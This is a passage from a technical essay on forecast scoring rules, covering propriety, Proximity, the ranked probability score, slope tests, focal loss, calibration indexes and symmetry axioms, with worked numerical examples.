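Joyce's reply therefore fails if every proposition counts equally. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace had suggested in 2006 allowing for closeness by weighting the propositions differently. This works in the example, at least for forecasters who are certain. If only "hot", "rainy" and their negations count, the forecaster with one mistake has a penalty of 1/2 and the forecaster with two has a penalty of 1. The weights don't depend on the outcome, so a proper rule stays proper.

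Oddie argues that such weights can't solve the problem in general. He appeals to a principle he calls Proximity, according to which someone who divides her credence among several possibilities can't become less accurate by moving all of it to the one closest to the truth.

Suppose again that the day turns out hot and rainy. A hesitant forecaster gives 0.5 to hot and dry and 0.5 to cold and rainy, while a certain one gives 1 to hot and dry. Both put all their credence in outcomes that differ from the truth in one respect, so Proximity requires that the certain forecaster be no less accurate than the hesitant one. But under the Brier score for "hot" and "rainy", the certain forecaster's penalty is 0 + 1 = 1, and the hesitant forecaster's is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

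The fault isn't peculiar to the Brier score. Suppose a strictly proper rule gives perfect forecasts a penalty of zero. A forecaster with credence 0.5 must expect to do better by reporting 0.5 than by reporting 0 or 1, which means that

s(0.5,1) + s(0.5,0) is less than s(0,1), and also less than s(1,0).

If the rule is symmetric, the two penalties on the left are equal, so being half wrong about two things is penalized less than being completely wrong about one. Oddie uses this to prove that no suitable choice of weights reconciles propriety with Proximity. His proof covers weights fixed in advance by how the possibilities are arranged. With a somewhat stronger version of the principle, it also covers weights that depend on how close each proposition is to the truth.

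The proof assumes a symmetric rule, but in the weather example Proximity also fails with unequal penalties, at least when "hot" and "rainy" are scored with the same curves and equal weights. Adding the two inequalities shows that either 2 × s(0.5,1) is less than s(0,1), or 2 × s(0.5,0) is less than s(1,0). In the first case, Proximity fails on a hot, rainy day. In the second, it fails on a cold, dry day, when the same two forecasters are again one mistake from the truth. Under the hybrid rule, both forecasters get a penalty of 1 on the hot, rainy day, but on the cold, dry day the hesitant forecaster's penalty is 0.386 and the certain one's is infinite.

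Propriety and Proximity do conflict, then, so one has to give up one of them. Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, gives up Proximity. He argues that how a person spreads her credence over false possibilities can affect her accuracy even when closeness is not at issue, and he recommends weighted rules that reflect this.

He also shows what goes wrong when a rule depends only on the probability of the exact truth. Suppose A, B and C are all true. Someone gives 0.8 to the possibility that only A is false, 0.19 to the possibility that only A is true, and 0.003 to each of the three remaining possibilities in which A is true. She then learns that A is true and updates correctly. Her credence that all three are true rises from 0.003 to about 0.015, so her logarithmic penalty for the eight combinations falls from 5.81 to 4.19. But her credences in B and C each fall from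 about 0.81 to 0.03. Her total Brier score for A, B and C, scored separately, rises from 0.72 to 1.88. That seems the better assessment, because she has exchanged one large error for two.

Schoenfield (2022), in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, likewise objects that Proximity is too strong. It assumes that only the amount of credence a person gives to the truth and the closeness of the rest of her credence to the truth matter. Someone who values closeness can still prefer the hesitant forecaster because she spreads her credence more evenly over the falsehoods. Valuing closeness requires only that the closer of two forecasts be more accurate when other things are equal, and Schoenfield proves that proper rules can satisfy several conditions of this kind.

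This tradeoff is reasonable for anyone who scores forecasts that people will act on. Someone might take an umbrella after hearing the hesitant forecaster's 0.5 for rain, but not after hearing the certain forecaster's 0. Giving up propriety would be worse. Schoenfield imagines someone whose evidence supports a credence of 0.9 that there are eight planets and 0.1 that there is one. It would be odd for her to move the 0.1 to seven planets just because seven is closer to eight.

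Yet the absolute-value rule encourages that move. If one scores her credences that there is at most one planet, at most two, and so on up to seven, the move lowers her expected penalty from 1.26 to 0.78 under the absolute-value rule but raises it from 0.63 to 0.69 under the Brier score. In *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, Mărginean (2026) has since defended, against Oddie, a unified account of the two kinds of accuracy.

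### The ranked probability score

This problem often arises in practice when the outcomes have a natural order. Suppose a river service gives probabilities for no flood, a minor flood and a major flood. If a major flood follows, a forecaster who expected a minor flood was closer than one who expected none, and the service may want its scores to reflect this.

The ranked probability score does so by scoring thresholds instead of categories. For three categories there are two thresholds, "no flood" and "at most a minor flood". The scorer computes the probability of each from the forecast and adds the two squared errors. With K ordered categories there are K − 1 thresholds, and some scorers divide the total by K − 1. Apart from such constant factors, the score equals Schoenfield's Brier score for propositions of the form "there are at most m planets".

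Here are two forecasts for a day on which there is a major flood:

| Forecast: none, minor, major | Logarithmic | Brier, summed over categories | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 1.61 | 1.04 | 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.61 | 1.04 | 0.6² + 0.8² = 1.00 |

Both forecasts gave the major flood a probability of 0.2, so the logarithmic rule gives them the same score. The Brier score is also the same for both, because it penalizes 0.6 on a minor flood as much as 0.6 on no flood. The ranked score is better for the first forecast, which put more of its probability near the actual outcome.

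The ranked score is strictly proper because each threshold has its own Brier penalty and the threshold probabilities determine the whole forecast. If the first forecaster reported the second forecast instead of her own, her expected penalty would rise by (0.6 − 0.2)² = 0.16.

The ranked score fails the 2009 version of Extensionality when the list contains the three categories, because exchanging the probabilities of two false categories can change the score. It satisfies the axiom when the list contains the two thresholds instead, using one pair of curves for both and weighting them equally. The scorer expresses her view about which outcomes are close to each other when she chooses the events, so the rule itself needs no measure of closeness.

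A forecast with more probability near the truth does not always get the better score. Schoenfield proves that it does when two forecasts differ only by exchanging the probabilities of two outcomes on the same side of the truth, but it may not when the outcomes are on opposite sides. Suppose there are three planets and a forecast gives 0.91 to one planet, 0.05 to two, 0.03 to four and 0.01 to five. Exchanging the 0.05 and the 0.01 moves probability further from the truth, but the score improves from 1.751 to 1.683. The exchange lowers the probability of "at most two planets", which is false, from 0.96 to 0.92. Because the score squares the errors, reducing this large error improves the score by more than the small new errors on the other side worsen it.

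A river service can also combine thresholds with unequal penalties. If it applies the cubic rule to "at least a minor flood" and "at least a major flood", a forecaster who is certain of no flood gets a penalty of 2 when a major flood comes, and one who is certain of a major flood gets a penalty of 1 when no flood comes. The rule is still strictly proper, and the service can give the higher threshold more weight if it decides this in advance. To keep the penalties unequal in this direction, it must score only the "at least" events. Scoring "no flood" and "at most a minor flood" instead would swap the two penalties, and scoring all four events would make both penalties 3.

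## Checking that honest reporting is the best policy

The ranked probability score was easy to show proper because it is a sum of Brier penalties, which were already known to be proper. A scorer has to check an unfamiliar rule from scratch. She can't compare the expected penalties for every credence and every possible report, but if the two penalty curves are smooth, she only needs to compare their slopes.

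### The slope test

Write s′(b,1) and s′(b,0) for the slopes of the two curves at b. The test uses two ratios:

−s′(b,1)/(1 − b) and s′(b,0)/b.

The rule is proper if these ratios are equal and nonnegative at every b between 0 and 1. Their common value is the weight function, w(b). The rule is strictly proper if, in addition, there is no interval on which w(b) is always zero. In 2009 Joyce credited the test to a 1989 paper by Mark Schervish, who later worked on dominated forecasts.

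The test follows from the expected penalty. If a forecaster with credence p reports b, the slope of her expected penalty is

p × s′(b,1) + (1 − p) × s′(b,0).

If honesty is the best policy, this slope must be zero at b = p, whatever p is. Setting b = p and dividing by p(1 − p) shows that the two ratios must be equal at p. Conversely, if both ratios equal w(b), then s′(b,1) = −(1 − b)w(b) and s′(b,0) = b × w(b), and the slope becomes

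(b − p) × w(b).

When w(b) is positive, her expected penalty falls until b reaches p and rises after that. The polynomial rule in the section on Structure has slope (b − p)(1 + b²), so its weight function is 1 + b².

| Rule | −s′(b,1)/(1 − b) | s′(b,0)/b | Strictly proper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 2 | 2 | yes |
| Logarithmic | 1/[b(1 − b)] | 1/[b(1 − b)] | yes |
| Cubic | 3(1 − b) | 3(1 − b) | yes |
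| Hybrid | 1/(1 − b) | 1/(1 − b) | yes |
| Absolute-value | 1/(1 − b) | 1/b | no |
| Cubed distance | 3(1 − b) | 3b | no |

The hybrid rule and the absolute-value rule have the same penalty for a truth, as do the cubic rule and the cubed distance. Each pair differs only in the penalty for a falsehood. So a scorer who uses 1 − b as the penalty when the event happens has to penalize opposite mistakes unequally if she wants honest reports.

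When the ratios differ, the larger one determines the direction in which a forecaster will misreport. At the honest report, the slope of her expected penalty is p(1 − p) times the second ratio minus the first. If the first ratio is larger, the slope is negative, so she can lower her expected penalty by reporting a higher probability, and if the second is larger, by reporting a lower one. When she believes the probability is 0.7, the absolute-value rule has ratios of 3.33 and 1.43, so she exaggerates, and the cubed distance has ratios of 0.9 and 2.1, so she hedges.

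A spreadsheet is enough to estimate the slopes from penalties at nearby forecasts. Between 0.79 and 0.81, the hybrid penalty for a truth falls by 0.02 and the penalty for a falsehood rises by 0.0801. Dividing each change by the 0.02 step gives slopes of −1 and 4.004. Ignoring the minus sign, the ratios are 1/0.2 = 5 and 4.004/0.8 = 5.005, which agree within the error of the estimate. It is best to test several points, not only 0.5, because every symmetric rule passes at 0.5.

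Leonard Savage had found an equivalent test earlier. Let g(p) be the expected penalty of a forecaster who has credence p and reports it. As Joyce presents the result, a smooth rule is strictly proper if g curves downwards and the penalties have the form

s(b,v) = g(b) + (v − b) × g′(b),

where v is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Differentiating this gives (v − b) × g″(b), so both of Schervish's ratios equal −g″(b). The weight function therefore measures how sharply g bends. For the Brier score g(b) = b(1 − b), which bends equally everywhere, and for the hybrid rule g(b) = −(1 − b) ln(1 − b), which bends more and more sharply towards 1.

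Savage's form can also be shown on a graph. For a fixed report b, the expected penalty is a straight line in the forecaster's credence, and it touches the curve g at b. Because g curves downwards, the line lies above the curve everywhere else. For example, the line for a Brier report of 0.9 has a height of 0.25 at credence 0.7, where the curve has a height of 0.21. The difference of 0.04 is the extra expected penalty for reporting 0.9 instead of 0.7.

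### Penalties that depend on a power of the distance

A scoring rule can pass Structure and Extensionality and still fail this test. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the truth raised to some power z, so that s(b,1) = (1 − b)^z and s(b,0) = b^z, and the scorer averages it over all the events. For every positive z, the penalty is continuous, never negative and grows without limit, and it depends only on credences and truth-values, so the rule passes Structure and both versions of Extensionality. It also passes Normality. But the two ratios are z(1 − b)^(z−2) and z × b^(z−2), which are equal everywhere only if z is 2.

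When z is greater than 1, the report q that minimises the expected penalty satisfies

q/(1 − q) = [p/(1 − p)]^y, with y = 1/(z − 1),

or equivalently q = p^y/(p^y + (1 − p)^y). The forecaster takes her odds and raises them to the power y. If her credence is 0.8, her odds are 4 to 1. With z = 3 she takes the square root, which gives odds of 2 to 1 and a report of 0.667. With z = 1.5 she squares them and reports 0.941. When z is 1 or less, she reports certainty.

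| Power z | Best report at credence 0.6 | At 0.8 | At 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.692 | 0.941 | 0.997 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.551 | 0.667 | 0.813 |
| 4 | 0.534 | 0.614 | 0.727 |

When z = 3, a forecaster with a credence of 0.8 has an expected penalty of 0.109 for reporting it honestly. Hedging with a report of 0.667 lowers the expected penalty to 0.089, a reduction of about 18 per cent.

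The absolute-value rule goes wrong even without expectations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences*, by Richard Pettigrew, considers three propositions of which exactly one is true. Someone with no reason to favour any of them gives each a credence of 1/3, and her total penalty is 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3. Someone who gives all three a credence of 0 is contradicting herself, since one of them has to be true, but her total penalty is only 1. She does better whichever proposition is true. Under the Brier score the totals are 0.67 and 1, so the sensible credences win. (Patrick Maher has defended the absolute-value score all the same, and a later section considers his defence.)

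### Multiplying the penalty when the event fails

A scorer who thinks false alarms are three times as bad as misses might take the Brier score and triple the penalty whenever the event doesn't happen. This makes the rule improper. The two ratios become 2 and 6, so forecasters gain by reporting lower probabilities than they believe.

The size of the distortion is the same for every strictly proper rule. If the scorer multiplies s(q,0) by k, the expected penalty is

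p × s(q,1) + k(1 − p) × s(q,0).

Dividing this expected penalty by p + k(1 − p), which doesn't depend on the report, gives the ordinary expected penalty of someone whose credence is p/(p + k(1 − p)). A strictly proper rule leads that person to report her credence, so the real forecaster also reports p/(p + k(1 − p)), which amounts to dividing her odds by k.

With k = 3, a forecaster whose credence is 0.7 reports 0.44, because her expected penalty is then 0.394, compared with 0.504 if she is honest. A forecaster with credence 0.9 reports 0.75, and one with credence 0.25 reports 0.1. The scorer wanted to discourage overstatement, but this penalty leads forecasters to understate their credences at every level, which makes their reports too cautious near the top of the scale and overconfident near the bottom.

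The same thing happens in reverse if a river service multiplies the penalty for missed floods. If the factor is nine, a forecaster who thinks a flood has a 10 per cent chance does best to announce 50 per cent.

If all the forecasters respond this way, the scorer can recover their credences by multiplying their reported odds by k. But some forecasters won't have worked out the best response, and others will report honestly on principle. The scorer can't tell whether a report of 0.44 means 0.44 or 0.7, and honest forecasters will tend to get worse scores than equally well-informed colleagues who aren't honest. The cubic and hybrid rules avoid this because their two curves are matched to each other, and changing one alone, even by a constant factor, would break the match.

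### Scoring only the notable outcomes

In the extreme case, k = 0, forecasts count only if the event happens. Any forecaster who thinks the event is possible then does best to say it is certain.

In informal settings, people often evaluate forecasts only after a catastrophe. After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, the press praised economists who had predicted it and seldom asked how many other crises they had predicted. After the L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people in 2009, Italian prosecutors tried six scientists and a government official for failing to warn the public. A court sentenced all seven to six years in prison in 2012, and the Supreme Court in Rome acquitted the scientists three years later. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses both examples. The dilemma is that evaluating forecasts this way makes always predicting a catastrophe a worthwhile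 strategy.

They use a simulation of 10,000 cases to show how misleading such an evaluation can be. Each outcome is the sum of a signal and random noise. The best forecaster knows the signal and forecasts it. An uninformed forecaster always forecasts 0, the long-run average. An extremist knows the signal but always adds 2.5 to it.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, largest 5% of outcomes |
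|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Uninformed | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist's error over all the cases is about ten times the best forecaster's, but he ranks first on the cases with the largest outcomes. These forecasts are single numbers, but Lerch and colleagues point out that the same dilemma arises for probability forecasts.

A fair check of a forecaster's calibration selects cases by what she said, not by what happened. One can look only at the days on which she said 0.8, but not only at the days on which it rained, because even the best forecaster will usually have said less than 1 on those days. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) likewise warns that sorting forecasts by outcome is enough to bias the evaluation, making calibrated forecasts seem to have underestimated the extremes.

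This problem now affects comparisons between AI weather models and older models based on physics. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models (Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora) with the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, using forecasts of record-breaking heat, cold and wind for the same places and times in 2022. When the scores counted only the records that occurred, the physics-based model tended to do best. When they covered all the cases but gave more weight to extremes, the AI models generally did better. The AI models predicted records too rarely, so most of their penalties came from misses. The physics-based model predicted records more often, and its penalties came mainly from false alarms, which the first kind of score ignores.

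One of the weighted scores in this study is a squared error that counts only the part of the scale above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is a record of 40 degrees. If the forecast is 38 and the temperature reaches 42, the penalty for the miss is 4. If the forecast is 42 and the temperature reaches only 38, the penalty for the false alarm is 12, three times as much. Unlike the tripled Brier score, though, this score doesn't reward shading the forecast, because a forecaster who reports the average of the temperatures she expects can't lower her expected penalty by reporting anything else. The score's weakness is that if her average is 30 degrees, she can report any figure up to 40 without increasing her expected penalty.

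### Using calibration as a score

Some scorers try to avoid choosing a penalty by grading forecasters on calibration. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy introduced a numerical measure of calibration. The scorer groups forecasts by their stated probability, and for each group she squares the difference between that probability and the frequency with which the events happened. The calibration index is the average of these squares, weighted by group size, and a perfect score is zero.

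A forecaster can improve this index by moving forecasts between groups. Suppose she has said 0.8 on eight days and it rained on all of them. Her index is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, because she should have been more confident. She is now certain, correctly, that the next two days will be dry. If she forecasts 0 for both days, her index improves only to 0.032. If she instead says 0.8 for both, which she knows is badly wrong, it will have rained on exactly eight of her ten 0.8 days, and her index will be a perfect 0.

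Joyce's four-proposition example from 1998 shows the same fault. The first two propositions are true and the last two false. The table adds a fourth set of credences to his three, as well as a second index that Murphy defined.

| Credences | Calibration index | Discrimination index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1, 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |
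| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

Joyce imagines a person with the credences in the third row who has strong evidence for the first two propositions. The person then learns that exactly two of the four are true, but not which. The sensible response is to become more confident that the last two are false, as in the fourth row. But if she wants a perfect calibration index, she should ignore her evidence and lower her first two credences to 0.5, as in the first row.

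The discrimination index measures how well she has separated the truths from the falsehoods. It is zero if every group contains only truths or only falsehoods, and it is largest, at 0.25, if every group is half and half. Murphy showed that the two indexes add up to the average Brier score. The trick doesn't work under the Brier score because lowering her credences to 0.5 takes 0.13 off the calibration index but adds 0.25 to the discrimination index. The calibration index is still useful for finding what is wrong with someone's forecasts.

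### Focal loss

People who train classifiers face the same choice of penalty. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs such as images into categories, and it usually gives each category a probability. Training adjusts the program to reduce its average penalty, or loss, on examples with known answers. The standard loss is the logarithmic rule, known in the field as cross-entropy. Focal loss, introduced in 2017, multiplies the logarithmic penalty by (1 − b)^γ, where b is the probability the classifier gave to the correct category and γ is a number the designer chooses. If γ is 2 and the classifier gave the correct category a probability of 0.9, the penalty is a hundredth of the logarithmic one, so training concentrates on the harder examples.

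This factor depends on the stated probability, which is the kind of weight that the section on Extensionality warned against. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, prove that focal loss is not strictly proper for any γ above zero. With two categories, the probabilities that minimise it are too moderate unless they are 0, 0.5 or 1. For example, if γ is 2 and the true probability is 0.9, the best report is about 0.69. With many categories, they can also be too extreme, but never when the largest stated probability is above 0.5.

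The damage is limited in two respects. The category with the highest stated probability is still the one with the highest true probability, so someone who only needs the most likely answer loses nothing. And there is a formula that converts the stated probabilities back into the true ones. For two categories it is an instance of a more general result that the statistician Dennis Lindley published in 1982. Lindley showed that under a wide range of rules, proper or not, one can turn reasonable reports into numbers that obey the laws of probability with the formula

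s′(b,0)/[s′(b,0) − s′(b,1)].

If the rule is proper, this is just b. For focal loss with γ = 2, it turns 0.69 back into 0.9.

The conversion assumes that training has found the probabilities that minimise the expected loss, and often it hasn't. Large networks can come close to memorising their training examples, and their probabilities are then too extreme. Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that focal loss can improve calibration in such cases, since its bias towards moderate probabilities partly cancels the network's bias towards extreme ones. On a standard set of small images, a network with 8 layers was best calibrated with no focal correction (γ = 0), one with 20 layers with γ = 1, and one with 110 layers with γ = 2. With only a tenth of the data, the largest network was best calibrated with γ = 3.

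An improper rule can therefore give better probabilities than a proper one if its bias offsets an opposite bias from another source. But the designer has to find the right amount of bias by trial and error, and that amount changes with the size of the network and the amount of data. Across 30 other datasets, focal loss without the conversion was less desirable than the ordinary logarithmic loss in most cases.

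### Why require propriety at all?

A weather service has a reason to want a proper rule because it wants to know what its forecasters believe. Philosophers can't use this reason, because they are scoring the beliefs themselves rather than reports of them. Several have still argued that a measure of accuracy should be strictly proper.

One argument, which Joyce adapts from Allan Gibbard, is about people who are modest, meaning that by their own credences they expect some other credences to be more accurate. Joyce thinks modesty undermines itself, much as it does to say "it is raining, but I don't believe it". A modest person relies on her credences to estimate everything else, yet by those same credences she should rely on different ones. So if a measure of accuracy makes someone modest when her credences are plainly the right ones, the measure must be flawed.

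The argument needs some credences that are plainly right, and known chances supply them. Someone who knows that a die is fair, and knows nothing else about the next throw, should have a credence of 5/6 that it won't land on six. Under the absolute-value rule, she would expect to be more accurate if she were certain that it won't. Any other probability could also be a known chance, so the measure has to allow all of them, which amounts to strict propriety. The argument takes expectations only from credences that obey the laws of probability, so it avoids the mistake for which Joyce criticised Rosenkrantz in 1998. It won't persuade those who, like Maher, reject the premise about modesty.

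Gibbard was concerned with action, since a modest person can't sensibly use her credences to decide what to do. This suggests another argument for propriety. Dawid and Musio show that scoring a forecast by the losses of someone who acts on it always gives a proper rule. A forecaster who reports q makes the user choose whichever action is best if q is correct. If her credence is really p, she can't expect that action to turn out better than the one that is best given p, so she can't expect to gain by reporting q. A single decision may give a rule that is proper but not strictly proper, because many different reports lead to the same action. Averaging over a suitably varied range of decisions makes the rule strictly proper, and the range determines its weight function, as a later section explains. People who care about accuracy only because it improves their decisions therefore have a reason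 to want propriety too.

Joyce's main theorem in 2009 rests on a requirement that looks weaker, which he calls Coherent Admissibility. If a set of credences obeys the laws of probability, no other set may do at least as well in every possible case. The original definition ruled out a rival only if it also did strictly better in at least one case, but Joyce later deleted this clause because his proof needs the stronger condition. Under the absolute-value rule, credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.3 in no rain have a total penalty of 0.6 if it rains and 1.4 if it doesn't. Credences of 0.5 and 0.1 have the same penalties, even though they break the laws of probability by adding up to 0.6 instead of 1. Only the original definition allows this tie.

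The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Joyce's argument for the requirement in steps:

1. Any coherent set of credences could match the objective chances.
2. If someone learns what the chances are and nothing more, the only rational response is to adopt them as her credences.
3. So every coherent set of credences is the only rational response to some possible evidence.
4. If a rival set did at least as well in every case and better in some, it would be rational to adopt the rival instead.
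5. So no coherent set can have such a rival.

It notes that one can argue for strict propriety in nearly the same way. If a set of credences is the only rational response to the evidence, expecting no harm from switching to another set can't make the switch rational.

Alan Hájek objects to the first step. There may be no objective chance that a moral claim or a mathematical conjecture is true, so credences in such propositions might never match any chances. This objection is weaker against a rule that uses the same pair of curves for every proposition. Such a rule scores a credence of 0.7 in a conjecture exactly as it scores a credence of 0.7 in rain, so it is enough that some proposition could have a chance of 0.7.

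The second objection is harder to answer. Suppose a mischievous god convinces someone that the only rational response to her evidence is a set of credences that breaks the laws of probability. If she ought to adopt it, the same steps show that this set can't have a better rival either, which is the opposite of what Joyce wants to prove. He could reply that the second step applies only to coherent credences, but he can't assume that coherent credences are special in an argument meant to show that they are. This is a serious problem for a defence of probabilism, but it matters much less to someone choosing a scoring rule, since she already accepts the laws of probability and only wants forecasters to be free to say 0.7 when 0.7 is right.

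The requirement is also stronger than it looks. Suppose five evenly matched teams enter a tournament, and someone states her credence, for each team, that it will not win. Exactly four of these five propositions will be true. If she says 0.8 for each and the penalty is the cubed distance, her total penalty is 4 × 0.2³ + 0.8³ = 0.544 whichever team wins. If she says 0.667 for each, her total is only 0.444 whichever team wins, although her credences no longer obey the laws of probability. These totals are exactly five times the expected penalties of a single forecaster with credence 0.8 who reports 0.8 or 0.667, so the gain that forecaster would expect from misreporting becomes certain across the five propositions.

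A similar list exists for every fraction. Suppose a rule adds up penalties from a single pair of curves, and we apply Coherent Admissibility to such lists as well as to partitions. Then anyone whose credence is a fraction must expect the lowest penalty from reporting that credence. For continuous rules, this guarantees propriety.

J. Robert G. Williams and Pettigrew reach propriety through the same kind of list, but they start from a remark by Frank Ramsey about toadstools. Ramsey supposed that someone will always think the same way about all yellow toadstools, and asked what degree of belief that they are unwholesome would be best for her. He answered that it should equal the proportion that are unwholesome. Williams and Pettigrew turn this into a calibration test for measures of inaccuracy. For any list of propositions, among people who give them all the same credence, the measure must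 rank as most accurate the person whose credence equals the proportion of truths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a continuous rule that adds up separate penalties passes this test if and only if it is strictly proper.

The trick with the rainy days doesn't work against this use of calibration, because the test compares only people who put the whole list into one group, so nobody can gain by moving forecasts between groups. The test doesn't imply that better calibrated people are more accurate in general. It also doesn't use expectations or chances, so it avoids the objections to Joyce's argument.

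This depends on agreeing with Ramsey. If two propositions out of three are true, the absolute-value rule gives a total penalty of 4/3 to someone who says 2/3 for each, and only 1 to someone who is certain that all three are true. A defender of the rule could say this is right, because the person who is certain gets two of the three exactly correct. That defense treats credences as guesses, but if they are estimates, as Joyce holds, 2/3 is the better answer.

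The test doesn't require equal penalties for opposite mistakes. Under the hybrid rule, someone who says x for each of the three propositions has a total of

2(1 − x) − x − ln(1 − x),

which is smallest when x is 2/3.

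## The axioms that do forbid unequal penalties

The hybrid rule passes the slope test, the calibration test and both versions of Extensionality, so none of these forbids penalizing overstatement more than understatement. Most of the axioms that do forbid it are symmetry conditions, but "symmetry" has several meanings in this literature. The logarithmic rule is symmetric in one common sense but not in two others, so a scorer who asks for a symmetric rule needs to know which sense she wants.

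### Three kinds of symmetry for a single event

The mildest kind is 0/1-symmetry. It requires s(b,1) to equal s(1 − b,0), so that stating 0.9 for an event that fails costs as much as stating 0.1 for one that happens. A proper rule's curves have slopes −(1 − b)w(b) and b × w(b), where w is the weight function. Differentiating both sides of the requirement therefore gives

−(1 − b)w(b) = −(1 − b)w(1 − b),

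or w(b) = w(1 − b). Errors around 0.2 must matter as much as errors around 0.8. Conversely, any proper rule with such a weight function is 0/1-symmetric, as long as a perfect forecast gets the same penalty whether or not the event happens.

This says nothing about overstating and understating the same probability. To compare those, we need the excess penalty, which is the extra expected penalty for reporting q when the true probability is p. The slope of the expected penalty at t is (t − p)w(t), so the excess penalty is

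∫ from p to q of (t − p)w(t) dt.

For the Brier score this is (q − p)².

A scorer might want overstating by d to cost the same as understating by d, whatever the true probability is. In terms of the distance u from p, she is asking that

∫ from 0 to d of u × w(p + u) du = ∫ from 0 to d of u × w(p − u) du

for every p and d. If w is continuous, differentiating with respect to d gives w(p + d) = w(p − d). Any two probabilities are equally far from the point halfway between them, so w must have the same value at both. The weight function is therefore constant, which leaves only the Brier score and its multiples.

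She might instead want reporting q when p is true to cost the same as reporting p when q is true. Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, made this demand, which he called neutrality. Subtracting one excess penalty from the other turns it into

∫ from p to q of (2t − p − q)w(t) dt = 0.

Differentiating with respect to q shows that (q − p)w(q) equals the integral of w from p to q. Differentiating with respect to p shows that (q − p)w(p) equals the same integral. So w(p) = w(q), which again leaves only the Brier score.

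The table gives excess penalties for errors of 0.2.

| Rule | w(t) | True 0.7, report 0.9 | True 0.7, report 0.5 | True 0.9, report 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 2 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Logarithmic | 1/[t(1 − t)] | 0.154 | 0.082 | 0.116 |
| Spherical | [t² + (1 − t)²]^(−3/2) | 0.033 | 0.054 | 0.039 |
| Cubic | 3(1 − t) | 0.010 | 0.026 | 0.014 |
| Hybrid | 1/(1 − t) | 0.130 | 0.047 | 0.090 |

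The logarithmic and spherical rules are both 0/1-symmetric, but they differ in which error they penalize more. When the true probability is 0.7, the logarithmic rule penalizes exaggeration more because it gives more weight to the ends of the scale, while the spherical rule penalizes caution more because it gives more weight to the middle. When the true probability is 0.3, exaggeration means understating the probability rather than overstating it, so each rule penalizes the opposite direction more. Unlike the cubic and hybrid rules, neither favours "yes" over "no".

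### Normality

Under Normality, the 1998 axiom, a penalty may depend only on distances from the truth. For a single event, this amounts to 0/1-symmetry, so Normality allows the logarithmic rule and many others, but not the cubic or hybrid rules.

In 2009 Joyce derived Normality from 0/1-symmetry and the stronger version of Extensionality. For a partition, where exactly one proposition is true, 0/1-symmetry compares one person's score when one proposition is true with another person's score when a different one is true. The scores must be equal if the two people's credences in each of those two propositions add up to 1 and all their other credences agree.

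Suppose two people's credences are the same distance from the truth at each position. If the true proposition is in the same position on both lists, the credences must match, and Extensionality makes the scores equal. If it is in different positions, one person's credence at each of those two positions must be 1 minus the other's, and 0/1-symmetry makes the scores equal. Normality is weaker than the two axioms together, because it lets a scorer give different propositions different weights.

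Joyce supports 0/1-symmetry with an example of two counterparts in different possible worlds. Jack has a credence of 0.8 in a proposition and 0.4 in its negation, and the proposition is true in his world. Mack has credences of 0.2 and 0.6, and the proposition is false in his world. Each is 0.2 from the truth about the proposition and 0.4 from the truth about its negation, so it seems unfair to say that one is doing better. The Brier score gives both a total penalty of 0.20. The hybrid rule gives Jack 0.311 and Mack 0.423, and the cubic rule gives Jack 0.184 and Mack 0.116.

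The story is less useful for a scorer than it looks. Jack's credences add up to 1.2 and Mack's to 0.8. If both obeyed the laws of probability, scoring the proposition together with its negation would give them equal totals even under a lopsided rule, as the section on Extensionality showed. When a scorer looks at only one side of each question, unequal penalties seem unfair only if her choice of side was arbitrary. That is plausible for "the incumbent will win", but much less so for "this answer is correct". Joyce lets his readers decide whether to accept the condition.

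It is also easy to misjudge which rules satisfy it. Joyce lists as 0/1-symmetric a family of strictly proper rules called power scores, with penalties

s(b,1) = 1 − z × b^(z−1) + (z − 1)b^z and s(b,0) = (z − 1)b^z.

Their weight function is z(z − 1)b^(z−2), which is symmetric only when z is 2, which gives the Brier score. When z is 3, the penalty is 1.458 for stating 0.9 for an event that doesn't happen, and 0.972 for stating 0.1 for one that does. This rule is twice the mirror image of the cubic rule.

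### Weak Convexity and Maher's criticism

Two other axioms from 1998 concern compromises between equally inaccurate sets of credences. Under Weak Convexity, the set halfway between the two is more accurate than either. Joyce based this on the idea that "extremism in the pursuit of accuracy is no virtue". If a change to a person's credences doesn't make them more accurate, making the same change again shouldn't either.

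Patrick Maher objected in 2002 that this reasoning supports only a weaker axiom, on which the halfway set is no worse than the other two. The difference matters for the absolute-value rule. Suppose two propositions are true, and one person has credences of 0.9 and 0.5 in them while another has 0.5 and 0.9. Each has a total penalty of 0.6, as does a third person halfway between them, with credences of 0.7 and 0.7. The weaker axiom allows this tie, but Joyce's does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Maher also proved that Joyce's 1998 theorem fails if the weaker axiom replaces the original.

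Maher thought the absolute-value rule was a plausible measure of inaccuracy, and therefore a counterexample to the axiom. He argued that it is natural to measure a credence's inaccuracy by its distance from the truth and to add up the distances. People do something similar when they average a student's marks to get a final grade.

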